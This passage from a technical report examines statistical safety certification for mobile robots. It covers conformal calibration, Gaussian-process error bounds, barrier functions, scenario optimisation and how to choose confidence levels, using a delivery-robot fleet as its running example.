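A stronger remedy is to calibrate each kind of situation separately. The rank argument works within any group of trips that the engineers define in advance, so 19 school trips are enough for a 5% level on school trips. Collecting them takes about 1,900 trips in all, or two days of operation. A 0.1% level requires 999 school trips, which take about 100 days to collect. The robot must also identify which group it is in before it chooses a margin. It can detect that it is near a school at closing time, but not that a child behind a van is about to run out.

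Engineers can also calibrate on dangerous cases alone. Nath and colleagues use only images that break the safety rule to set the threshold of the classifier that marks forbidden states, so that it recognises at least a chosen share of such images. Feldman and colleagues calibrate a warning system on the states where a person watching the robot stopped it as unsafe. Their method can work with as few as 25 unsafe examples, but with 25 it cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 3.8%. These guarantees limit missed dangers but not false alarms, so a classifier that marks everything as forbidden would satisfy them.

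If the robot cannot recognise the dangerous group, the company can lower α for all trips. A group that makes up a share w of trips then has an average miss rate of at most α/w. For school trips, which make up 1% of trips, an α of 0.05% guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% and requires at least 1,999 calibration trips. Separate calibration requires about as many, but lowering α for all trips makes the robot keep the wider margin on every street. If a child runs out on 1 trip in 1,000, the same 5% limit for those trips requires an α of 0.005% and at least 19,999 calibration trips.

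## Certificates computed from a learned model of the robot's motion

A conformal margin treats the motion model as a black box and measures how far the robot strays from its plans. Engineers can also compute a certificate from the model itself. Suppose the company's model predicts where the robot will be in a tenth of a second, given its position, speed, the wetness of the paving and the command. If the company knows how wrong each prediction can be, it can prove that no motion within those limits takes the robot off the kerb. Or it can train a neural network to separate safe states from unsafe ones and check the network on random samples. The proof needs an assumption about the robot's true motion that data cannot confirm. The random check doesn't need that assumption, but it often covers only single moments, and the company has to certify whole trips.

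### Bounding the model's error

A common tool for the proof is Gaussian process regression, which fits a curve to noisy measurements and also shows how uncertain the curve is at every point. Let x stand for the robot's state and command together, and let f(x) be the robot's true distance from the kerb one step later. The engineers choose a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how similar f should be at two points. A typical kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as the points move apart, at a rate that depends on a length scale. From a list of measurements y, the engineers compute

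μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₓ.

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, kₓ holds those between x and each measured point, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise. μ is the estimate, and σ is small near the measurements and large far from them.

The certificate needs a factor β for which

P_data ( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

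Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a β that follows from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori and that engineers can compute:

β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

B is an upper limit on the complexity of f, measured by the norm of f in the kernel's function space (the RKHS norm). This norm is large for functions that bend sharply within one length scale. R limits the noise, so large measurement errors must be at least as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation R. The determinant grows with more measurements and with measurements that are farther apart. The confidence level has little effect on β. If R² equals λ and the determinant term is 20, lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises β from B + 5.1 to B + 6.9.

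### From the error bound to a barrier function

Let h be a barrier function that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The robot stays safe if every step satisfies

h(next state) ≥ γ h(current state),

with a fixed γ between 0 and 1. After t steps, h is at least γᵗ times its starting value, which is still positive.

The engineers can't check this condition directly, because they know only the predicted next state. If a prediction error of one metre changes h by at most H, they can require instead that

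h(predicted next state) − Hβσ(x) ≥ γ h(current state).

This implies the original condition whenever the error bound holds. For the kerb, h can be the distance to the edge, so H is 1. If the robot is 50 cm from the kerb and γ is 0.8, its next distance must be at least 40 cm. The model predicts a distance of 46 cm for some steering command, with a σ of 1 cm. If β is 4, the worst case is 42 cm and the robot may carry out the command, but if β is 10, the worst case is 36 cm and the robot has to pick a gentler one.

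Because the error bound covers all x at once, the risk doesn't build up from step to step as it does with a failure bound per window. With confidence 1 − δ, the robot never leaves the safe region, however long it drives, provided that f doesn't change and at least one command passes the check in every state the robot reaches. Gusts of wind and shoves from passers-by need a separate limit. If the robot's state has several coordinates, each needs its own model, and the company has to divide δ among the models.

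The same reasoning works when the robot's state is uncertain. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the error of the state estimate and enlarges the obstacle to match. The true state then avoids the obstacle over the whole planning period with probability at least 1 − α.

### Replacing β with a constant

Much of the evidence on how engineers use β comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm tunes a controller on a real machine and may try only settings that it can show to be safe. The best-known version, SafeOpt, relies on the error bound above. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants voided the guarantee by replacing the derived β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

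Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a bell curve, so a β of 2 gives about 95% confidence at a single point, provided f is a random draw from the model's prior distribution. The certificate, however, is about one fixed f, and its bound must hold at every point and after every new measurement. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that engineers started using constants for β because one older formula gives very large values and another is hard to evaluate.

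Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when β is set below its derived value. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the derived β is always above 10, and set β to 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, the function left the band somewhere for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the rate must have varied widely between functions. This is probably because the measurements came from only a quarter of the range on which they checked the bound, so the outcome depended mostly on how each function behaved in the rest.

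They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β at 2, and in none with the derived β, the correct norm and δ at 1%.

### What the data cannot show

The derived β requires a value for B, an upper limit on the norm, but measurements can only give a lower limit. Even if the robot brakes as expected in 100 tests on different surfaces, the true function could still dip sharply between the tested points, for example where wet leaves cover a metal grating. A function with such a dip has a larger norm than the smoothest curve through the same measurements, and no finite number of tests can rule it out. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let engineers derive an upper limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

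Guessing B is risky whether the guess is too low or too high. With B set to 2.5 instead of 10, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, although δ allowed only about 100. If B is far too high, the error band becomes so wide that the algorithm cannot show any new setting to be safe, and the search gets stuck. Engineers have little intuition for the norm, so they can hardly tell whether a guess is cautious. If the kernel's length scale is wrong, f may lie outside the function space, and then no B is large enough.

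### A limit on the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on two quantities that engineers understand better. One is a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of distance. The other is E, the largest possible measurement error. A single measurement yᵢ at the point xᵢ then gives

f(x) ≥ yᵢ − E − L d(xᵢ, x),

where d is the distance between the two points. The proof is short: f(xᵢ) is at least yᵢ − E, and f cannot fall by more than L d(xᵢ, x) between xᵢ and x.

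The company could use this to find a safe top speed. Let f be the gap left between the robot and a dummy after an emergency stop. In a test at 1.2 metres per second, the gap is 60 cm, measured to within 5 cm, and the engineers know that it shrinks by at most 10 cm for every extra 0.1 metres per second. If the gap must stay above 30 cm, they can safely try any speed up to 1.45 metres per second.

This guarantee is certain rather than probable, as long as L and E are correct. The algorithm still uses a Gaussian process to decide which setting to try next, but β no longer affects safety, so engineers can tune it freely. However, there is no longer a proof that the search eventually finds the best setting it can reach safely. The guarantee also requires bounded noise, so it doesn't cover Gaussian noise.

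A value of L that is too low is as dangerous as a wrong B, but engineers are more likely to get L right because they can derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating L from tests on the robot doesn't help, because those tests would have to be safe before L is known. Some motions have no finite L. For example, a robot whose wheel slips over the edge of a kerb moves quite differently from one whose wheel stops a millimetre short.

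The slope limit can also replace βσ in the barrier condition. The allowance for error then grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest measurement, so the company needs measurements throughout the state space. The number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Training a barrier function and checking it

If engineers can't bound the model's error, they can train a neural network to act as the barrier function and test whether it works. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, did this for a robot arm that copies demonstrated movements. One network, f, gives the arm's velocity at every position. Another, B, is the barrier function, with the opposite sign convention from h: it must be zero or negative where the arm starts and positive inside obstacles. The last requirement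 is that

∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) is close to zero.

B therefore cannot increase as the arm approaches the boundary, and the arm never crosses into an obstacle. A third network similarly helps show that the arm reaches its goal.

They trained the networks together on random positions, with penalties for breaking the conditions. Then they searched for positions that still broke them, added these to the training data and repeated the process until the search found no more. Finally, they used conformal prediction on random positions to show, with at least 99% confidence, that at least 99% of positions satisfy all the conditions. By the zero-failure rule, 459 new random positions without a violation would be enough for this claim, however large the networks are. The method handled eight handwriting shapes with obstacles of almost any outline, and a real arm drew shapes from the set. It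 works only for stationary obstacles.

### The scenario approach

For simpler barrier functions, engineers can use the same samples for fitting and for certification. Suppose h is a weighted sum of d fixed functions and the engineers are looking for the weights. Safety imposes a constraint on the weights in every state, which makes infinitely many constraints. In the scenario approach, the engineers keep only the constraints from N random samples and find the best weights that satisfy them. If the problem is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and if

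N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

then with confidence 1 − δ the solution breaks the constraint at a new random sample with probability at most ε. With ε at 1%, δ at one in a million and ten weights, N is 4,764.

The number of weights, d, matters because the solution to a convex problem depends on at most d samples, and removing any other sample leaves it unchanged. If we leave out each of N + 1 samples in turn, the solution for the remaining N can violate the omitted sample's constraint only if the solution for all N + 1 depended on that sample. A new sample is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, as in the rank argument for conformal prediction, so the average violation rate is at most d/(N + 1). In the example this is 0.21%, and the rest of the 1% allows for an unlucky set of samples.

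Testing a finished barrier function on fresh data takes only 1,375 samples, all without a violation, for the same ε and δ. The scenario approach needs more because it fits the function to the same samples that certify it. It also doesn't cover neural networks, because they don't give convex problems. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that does cover them, but it depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. Even a VC dimension of 10 raises the requirement to about 49,000 samples, and large networks have far higher values. Certifying a neural barrier function therefore takes far fewer samples with a separate test set.

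### Barrier certificates for unknown dynamics

In a December 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues consider systems whose equations of motion and random disturbances are both unknown. They draw states uniformly from the safe region, observe where the system goes in one step, and fit a barrier function by linear programming. They do this in three ways. The sample sizes below are for systems with two state variables and δ set to one in a million.

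| Method | Samples | Guarantee for at least 95% of safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier, one disturbance per state | 15,053 pairs | the next state is safe with probability at least 95% |
| Robust barrier, many disturbances per state | 3,764 states, 45 disturbances each | the next state is safe with probability at least 95% |
| Stochastic barrier | 3,764 states, 1,357 disturbances each | a lower limit on this probability that varies from state to state |

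With one disturbance per state, the scenario approach limits the overall violation rate to 0.25%. At most 5% of states can then have a violation rate of 5% or more, because otherwise the overall rate would exceed 0.25%.

The guarantee with 45 disturbances per state is stronger than Wu and colleagues claim. Their proof shows that for 95% of states, the chance that any of 45 new disturbances breaks the condition is at most about 20%, so the chance for a single disturbance is at most 0.5%. They state 5% because they use a general inequality for this step, which they acknowledge is conservative.

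Both robust methods certified the same five of the nine test systems. For two of those five, a standard method with full knowledge of the equations found no certificate, because it has to allow for every possible disturbance, however rare. One of the four systems that the robust methods could not certify was a predator-prey model in which ordinary disturbances push the state out of the safe region. The stochastic barrier still gave useful limits there, because it bounds an average over disturbances.

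### Safe states and safe trajectories

A barrier function proves that a trajectory is safe only if its condition holds in every state along the way. The share of states where the condition holds therefore puts no limit on the share of trips where it holds throughout. Suppose a robot travels the length of a 100-metre pavement, and the condition fails only in a one-metre strip across the full width. The condition holds in 99% of positions, but it fails on every trip because the robot has to cross the strip. If the failing 1% were instead behind a locked gate, no trip would be affected. Even if failing states occurred purely at random, the risk of meeting one would build up over a trip's many steps, just as risk does over planning windows.

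Binny and colleagues' check does not support their claim that safe navigation is formally guaranteed from anywhere in the certified region. The condition on the arm's motion matters only in a narrow band around the boundary. If that band fills 5% of the workspace, violations in 1% of the workspace could cover a fifth of the band. A violation does not necessarily lead to a collision, but the certificate no longer rules one out.

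The one-step certificates have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying theirs at each step, but the certificate is for states drawn uniformly from the safe region, and after one step the robot's state is no longer drawn that way. The robot may move straight towards the 5% of states without a guarantee.

### Sampling whole trajectories

The most direct remedy is to sample trajectories instead of states. Lin and Bansal (2023) do this for backward reachable tubes in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. A backward reachable tube contains every starting state from which no control can prevent a collision within a given time. Computing the tube exactly on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so they use a neural network that approximates the tube and also supplies a control policy.

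In the main example, three cars drive at constant speed and avoid each other by steering, which gives nine state variables. The method draws random starting states from the region that the network marks as safe, simulates the full trajectory from each and counts the collisions. The same binomial formula used in testing a finished robot then gives the failure bound. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 trajectories were unsafe, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the region is safe.

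An earlier version of the method accepted only regions with no observed collisions. Allowing some collisions lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but enlarged the region from 56% to 81% of the state space. Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes. For a simulated rocket that has to land without entering no-go zones, no region met a failure bound of 0.01% with the original network, but 19% of the state space met it after retraining.

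*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* likewise defines its failure bound over trajectories. Its barrier functions take a compressed encoding of the robot's state as input.

Sampling trajectories closes the gap, but it has the limits of ordinary testing and takes as many runs as for a robot without a barrier function. The certificate covers only the length of the simulated runs. It also averages over starting states, so the company has to sample them in proportion to how often they occur on real trips. Lin and Bansal simulate with known equations and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. If the simulator is a learned model, its errors need a separate bound. The barrier function or tube is still useful because it shows the planner which states to avoid.

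### Imposing the condition in every state

The other way to close the gap is to require the barrier condition in all states and sample only the disturbances. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) develop such certificates in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. Suppose that, for all but a fraction ε of disturbances, the condition holds in every safe state. A trajectory can then leave the safe region only if it meets one of the exceptional disturbances, which happens with probability at most kε over k independent steps.

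To prove that a certificate holds in every state, engineers need the exact equations of motion and a way to check infinitely many states. Wu and colleagues do this with semidefinite programming on small numerical examples. A delivery robot with a camera and a neural policy has no equations simple enough for this kind of check.

Long trips also require many samples. A 15-minute trip has 9,000 steps at ten steps a second, so a bound of 0.1% per trip requires an ε of about one in nine million. With ten weights and δ at one in a million, the scenario formula gives about 430 million disturbances. The fleet would need 48 days to record them. They would also have to be independent, but a wet street disturbs the robot for many steps in a row. Testing the finished robot to the same bound and confidence takes 14 days if there are no failures.

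*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a probabilistic barrier condition for every state into the controller. At each step, a filter picks the command that satisfies this condition and is closest to the planned one. In the experiments, stricter versions of the condition led to fewer violations but left the filter with no acceptable command at lower noise levels.

A certificate for a fixed number of steps does not automatically extend to unlimited time. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that a guarantee without a time limit is possible only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set. This is a set of states that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. If the safe region contains no such set, the system eventually leaves the region with probability 1, wherever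 it starts.

The method first computes an invariant set, then uses sampled disturbances to certify that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches the set within a fixed number of steps and stays safe on the way. This requires known equations and a known limit on the disturbances. A delivery robot that counts a fall from the kerb as a failure might have an invariant set, such as standing still with the brake on. If contact with a person counts as a failure, the robot probably has no invariant set on a public pavement, because someone can always walk into it.

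### How well samples can map a reachable set

To keep the robot and people apart, some planners require the set of all places the robot could be after a given time. Engineers often estimate this reachable set by simulating the robot from random starting states and drawing a shape around the endpoints. The usual guarantee limits the probability that a new endpoint falls outside the shape. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues point out in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) that this guarantee can hold even when a rarely visited part of the set lies far from the estimate.

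They ask how many samples it takes to get within a distance r of every reachable state. Let n be the number of state variables, T the time, and L the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion, so that two nearby trajectories move apart by at most a factor of e^(LT). Apart from smaller factors, the answer is

N ≈ (e^(LT) / r)ⁿ.

There is a method that needs at most about this many samples if the set of starting states has no thin spikes and the sampling neglects no part of it. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method based on independent samples can do much better in the worst case. For starting states that fill a ball of radius 1, an accuracy of 0.1, LT equal to 1 and 95% confidence, their lower limit is about 210 samples with two state variables and about 7 million with six. Doubling the time multiplies the six-variable limit by 400.

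They also simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Based on the trends they fitted, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples for the two-link arm and 65 times as many for the four-link arm. An adaptive method that searches for extreme endpoints reduced these factors to about 7 and 23, but the number of samples needed still rose with each link. The lower limit doesn't strictly apply to adaptive methods, and the analysis covers only robots with a fixed controller.

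Failure bounds from sampled trajectories don't depend on the number of state variables, so they remain valid despite this result. If the robot enters some region of its reachable set on only 1 trip in 100,000, a certificate that allows failure on 1 trip in 1,000 can miss that region and still hold. The result matters when a planner treats everything outside the estimated set as free space and sends a second robot through it, or when conditions change and the robot starts to enter that region often.

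## Choosing the confidence level

Most examples so far have set δ, the chance of a false bound, to the usual 5%, which is often not the best choice. Where test runs are cheap, a company can make δ thousands of times smaller with little extra effort. But lowering the failure bound ε is expensive however the company tests.

### What each number costs

A test without failures takes about ln(1/δ)/ε trips, so the number of trips grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

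| Failure bound ε | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |

For a 1% bound, lowering δ from 5% to one in a million takes 1,076 more trips, or about one more day of fleet operation. Making the bound ten thousand times smaller while keeping δ at 5% takes ten thousand times as many trips, or about eight years.

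Samari and colleagues point out that in the scenario approach, too, δ can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ without a much larger sample. With ε at 1% and ten weights to fit, the formula gives 2,600 samples for a δ of 5% and 6,606 for a δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

A longer test that allows no failures also rejects more good robots. A robot that fails on 0.1% of trips has a 74% chance of completing 299 trips without a failure, but only a 25% chance of completing 1,375. The company can avoid this by allowing some failures. A test of about 2,530 trips with up to five failures also gives a 1% bound with δ at one in a million, and the same robot has a 96% chance of passing it.

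If the amount of calibration data is fixed, a smaller δ means a wider margin. For the pedestrian predictor with 199 calibration trips and a 5% limit on its miss rate, the margin is the fifth-largest error when δ is 5% and the second-largest when δ is 0.1%. A δ of one in a million requires at least 270 trips, so 199 trips give no valid margin.

### Why published levels differ so much

Samari and colleagues regard methods that need many independent runs as suitable mainly for simulators. A simulator can produce a thousand extra runs overnight, so a tiny δ is practical there, but usually not with real robots. Gao and colleagues calculate that 50 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound (δ = 0.05) of 5.8% on the failure rate. With δ at one in a million, the same trials would give a bound of 24%, which is too loose to be useful.

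The 90% in a paper on conformal prediction usually means an α of 10%, with no δ, so it is not a confidence level. Lowering α takes as much data as lowering ε.

### Levels in recent papers

The next table gives the levels in six papers from 2025 and 2026. The papers come from searches of recent preprints by method and from the literature already discussed. The sample is small, chosen for convenience, and has no papers on Gaussian processes or rare-event simulation, so it gives an idea of typical levels but doesn't show how common each one is.

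In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) certify a learned policy for a racing drone that has to overtake an opponent. In *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*, Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026) control robots whose physical properties are uncertain, such as a drone with a load on a cable of unknown length. Their controller simulates each plan with several guesses for these properties and checks whether the robot stays safe. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) puts calibrated regions around the predicted positions of pedestrians.

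| Method | Work | ε or α | δ | Unit | Data | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | GS and colleagues | 5% | 10% over nine noise settings | episode | 10,000 simulated episodes per setting | – |
| Scenario optimisation | Smith and colleagues | 10% | 0.1% | random starting state | 158 simulated runs | smallest values within the sample budget |
| Neural barrier function | Binny and colleagues | at most 1% | at most 1% | random position | – | – |
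| Conformal prediction | *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* | 10% | none | episode | 100 calibration episodes | – |
| Conformal prediction | Vahs and colleagues | 10% | none | planning window | 10 guesses per plan | best of four levels compared |
| Conformal prediction | *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* | 10% | none | prediction one or two steps ahead | – | – |

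Other recent papers use values in the same range. Li and colleagues set α to 10%, while Nath and colleagues set it to 10% or 40%. Wu and colleagues allow violations in 5% of states, but they set δ to one in a million.

A confidence level derived from a safety target would start from the harm people will tolerate, as the fleet's limit of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ serious contacts per trip does. Neither reason in the table concerns harm. Smith and colleagues chose the smallest values the drone had time to check during flight. They could have claimed a tighter bound of 4.3% at the same confidence level, because the zero-failure rule supports that bound after 158 runs without a failure.

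Vahs and colleagues compared guarantees of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% on a simulated drone, and found that 90% worked best. The drone stayed safe in 97, 100, 99 and 100 of 100 runs, respectively, and followed its path slightly less closely at 95% and 99%. The differences in safety are small enough to be due to chance. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it is based on only ten guesses. Even if the robot stays safe with all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 26%.

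The remaining levels are round numbers and look like conventions. GS and colleagues, for example, ran so many episodes that they could have chosen a far smaller δ. The two policies that passed without added noise would still have passed with δ set to one in a million.

What the percentage applies to often matters more than the percentage itself. For the modular robots, the 10% limit is on the chance of any error among about 200 predictions in an episode, whereas a 10% limit on each prediction would allow about 20 wrong ones per episode on average. A guarantee can also be lost after calibration. In the crowd-navigation work, the robot trims the calibrated regions for navigation, and according to the paper, the 10% level is then no longer guaranteed.

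### The gap between published bounds and safe ones

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argued that the failure bounds in robotics papers were far too loose for use among people. Their δ is this report's ε. For each way of modelling human movement, they looked for the lowest bound used in a simulation or an experiment.

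| Model of human movement | Lowest ε they found |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.001 |
| Motion model with Gaussian noise | 0.001 |
| Person who acts almost optimally, with random errors | 0.01 |
| Hidden Markov model, which infers a person's intention | 0.01 |
| Scenario optimisation | 0.01 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.05 |
| Quantile regression, which fits a region around a given share of paths | 0.05 |
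| Generative model, which produces random examples of paths | no explicit guarantee |

If the planning window is 10 seconds, a bound of 0.001 allows one safety violation about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues used US accident statistics to estimate that human drivers' violation probability is below 10⁻⁷ per window, and concluded that robots in safety-critical settings need about 10⁻⁸. For the delivery fleet, 10⁻⁸ per window would allow one violation about every three years.

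They then tested whether models of human behaviour can support such a bound. They used highD, a collection of car trajectories recorded by drones above German motorways, and cut the recordings into 10-second pieces. Each model used the first two seconds of a piece and the positions and speeds of nearby cars to predict a region that should contain the rest of the car's path with probability 1 − ε. They counted how often cars in the test data left the region.

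The task was unrealistically easy. Every test case had close matches in the training data, and the models were given each car's target lane. Only errors within a two-second replanning period counted, because a planner would then make a new plan. Even so, the Gaussian model was accurate only down to an ε of about 1%. Below that it was badly wrong, and mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better. At an ε of roughly 10⁻⁷, the region was also wide enough to reach into the neighbouring lanes.

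More data doesn't solve this problem if the bell curve is the wrong shape. In one test with artificial data, the true violation rate at low ε was about ten times the predicted rate, and enlarging the training set did not help.

Quantile regression doesn't assume a bell curve, but when ε is very small, too few recorded paths lie outside the region to locate its edge. Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest ε at which the predicted and actual miss rates roughly agreed was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If this trend continues, reaching an ε of 10⁻⁸ will take trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and lorries in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

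A theoretical lower limit on the data needed for learning follows the same trend, so another method probably could not do much better. Scenario optimisation reached a bound of about 10⁻⁴ with 40,000 similar trajectories before the computation became too heavy. Generative models would be too slow. At 0.05 seconds per predicted path, generating the 100 million paths needed for a bound of 10⁻⁸ would take nearly two months.

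The projection extends a trend over several powers of ten, so trillions of kilometres is a rough estimate. It is also the distance needed to learn an accurate region for each traffic situation. Checking a fixed set of predictions, averaged over all situations, takes much less driving. By the zero-failure rule, a bound of 10⁻⁸ on the miss rate at 95% confidence requires about 300 million independent windows without a miss. At 100 kilometres per hour, that is 83 million kilometres. But the average miss rate could be low even if the rate in rare situations is high, and the regions would have to be wide enough to produce no misses.

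The gap does not appear to have narrowed in the recent papers. The lowest limit among the six is 1%, ten times the lowest in 2021, and it applies to random positions of a robot arm among stationary obstacles. The comparison is rough because Cheng and colleagues searched specifically for the lowest values. Bounds can be lower in simulations with known equations, such as the 0.021% that Lin and Bansal certified for their three cars. That is still about 20,000 times 10⁻⁸, and the simulated cars, unlike people, follow a fixed policy.

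Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining independent components. Cheng and colleagues think this may work for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. They propose relying on rules of interaction instead. For example, a driver who has signalled that a merging car may go first must not then speed up and hit it. Engineers would write these rules as contracts, in which each side keeps to certain limits as long as the other does. Learned models would still predict what people usually do, while the contracts would rule out the most dangerous surprises.

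For the fleet, a rule might be that a pedestrian who has stopped for the robot doesn't step in front of it. The failure probability is then at most the probability that someone breaks a rule plus the probability that the robot fails while everyone obeys. Children who run out from behind vans break almost any such rule, and under the fleet's claim every contact counts as a failure, whoever is at fault. The company would therefore have to show that people hardly ever break the rules, which again requires data on rare events. Contracts seem more promising on motorways, where the law already requires drivers to follow most of the rules.

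### Setting δ for the fleet

The company should fix δ before it sees any results. Suppose it plans 400 trips and intends to claim a failure rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence if there are no failures and 90% confidence if there is one. A robot that fails on slightly more than 1% of trips then gets a certificate about 9% of the time. The procedure as a whole therefore has only 90% confidence, and the company should report that level even when there are no failures.

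The right value depends on what a false certificate would cost. Let L be this cost, c the cost of a test trip and q the share of designs reaching the test that are unsafe. In the worst case, all the unsafe designs are only just above the limit and pass with probability δ. For a test without failures, the expected cost per design is then about

qδL + c ln(1/δ)/ε,

which is lowest when δ = c/(εqL).

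Suppose a false certificate costs €2 million in recalls and compensation, half the designs are unsafe and ε is 1%. If a test trip costs €500, the best δ is 5%, which is a 95% confidence level. At €20 per trip the best δ is 0.2%, and at one cent per simulated trip it is one in a million. The usual 95% level can be sensible for expensive hardware tests and far too low for simulations.

The formula leaves out the cost of rejecting good robots. That cost is a reason to choose a larger δ, or a longer test that allows some failures. The formula also expresses injuries in money, which a city may not accept.

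Making δ much smaller than the other risks to the certificate has little benefit. If there is a 1% chance that the test routes don't represent the city, lowering δ from 0.1% to 10⁻¹⁰ hardly changes the chance of a false bound. The company would do better to spend the money on checking whether its routes represent the city.

### Dividing δ among components and releases

If five components share a δ of 5% equally, each needs 459 clean trips for a 1% bound, instead of the 299 it would need with the full 5%. The total cost is lowest when each component's share is proportional to its cost per test run divided by its failure bound. Suppose only two components share the 5%, each with a 1% bound, and the company tests perception on the street at €20 a trip and the pedestrian predictor in simulation at one cent a trip. With equal shares of 2.5%, each needs 368 trips. If the predictor gets 0.0025%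 and perception gets the rest, perception needs 299 trips and the predictor 1,055. This saves €1,380 on the street and adds about €7 in simulation.

Dividing α increases the amount of data required far more than dividing δ does. Dividing an α of 5% across a trip's 90 windows raised the minimum from 19 calibration trips to 1,799. Dividing a δ of 5% across 90 certificates, each with a 5% failure bound, raises the minimum for each certificate only from 59 failure-free runs to 147.

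Dividing δ also lets the company choose among candidates after seeing the results. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) looks for the policy that lets a team of robots communicate least without doing much worse. It runs each candidate and a reference policy in the same scenarios, then bounds how often only the candidate succeeds and how often only the reference does. A candidate passes if the lower bound on its success rate is no more than five percentage points below that of the reference. All the lower bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, so it is valid to pick the passing candidate that communicates least.

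Software releases need a budget too. If the company tests twenty unsafe versions, each with δ at 5%, the chance that at least one gets a certificate can be as high as

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

To keep this chance below 5%, the company can test each version with δ at 0.25%. For a 1% bound, that takes 597 clean trips per version instead of 299.

A company that doesn't know how many versions it will release can use a shrinking δ, such as 5%/(t(t + 1)) for version t. These values never add up to more than 5%, however many versions there are. The first version needs 368 clean trips, the 20th needs 900 and the 100th needs 1,216. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) similarly tightens its confidence requirement with each iteration of tuning a controller, and the number of samples grows only slightly.

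Failed tests also count towards the budget. If version 4.3 fails and the company retests it after a small fix, the second test is a new attempt with its own δ.

A robot that certifies its own plans while running can make hundreds of attempts in a few minutes. In 50 simulated flights, the drone of Smith and colleagues looked for a new certified region in 47% of 1,423 control steps, or about 670 times. With δ at 0.1% each time, the union bound on the chance of at least one false certificate is 67%. The actual risk is probably much smaller, because δ for a 10% bound falls to 6 in 100 million after 158 runs without a failure. However, the drone also shrinks the region and tries again whenever a run fails, and Smith and colleagues leave certifying this whole process to future work.

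### How many certified robots are unsafe

δ limits how often an unsafe robot passes the test. The share of certified robots that are unsafe also depends on how many unsafe robots take the test. Suppose half of 100 candidate designs are unsafe and pass 5% of the time, while the safe half pass 60% of the time. On average, 2.5 unsafe designs and 30 safe ones get a certificate, so 7.7% of the certified designs are unsafe.

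In general, if a share q of the candidates is unsafe and the safe ones pass with probability s, the unsafe share among certified designs is

qδ / (qδ + (1 − q)s).

If 90 of 100 candidate designs are unsafe, 43% of the designs that pass will be unsafe, compared with 0.9% if 10 of the 100 are unsafe. These figures assume the unsafe designs are only just above the limit, and both would be lower for worse designs because those pass less often.

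Lowering δ reduces the share of passing designs that are unsafe, but it requires more trips without a failure, so the test also rejects more safe designs. Going from 5% to 1% lengthens the test from 299 trips to 459. A safe design that passes the shorter test 60% of the time passes the longer one only 46% of the time. If half the candidates are unsafe, the unsafe share of passing designs falls from 7.7% to 2.1%.

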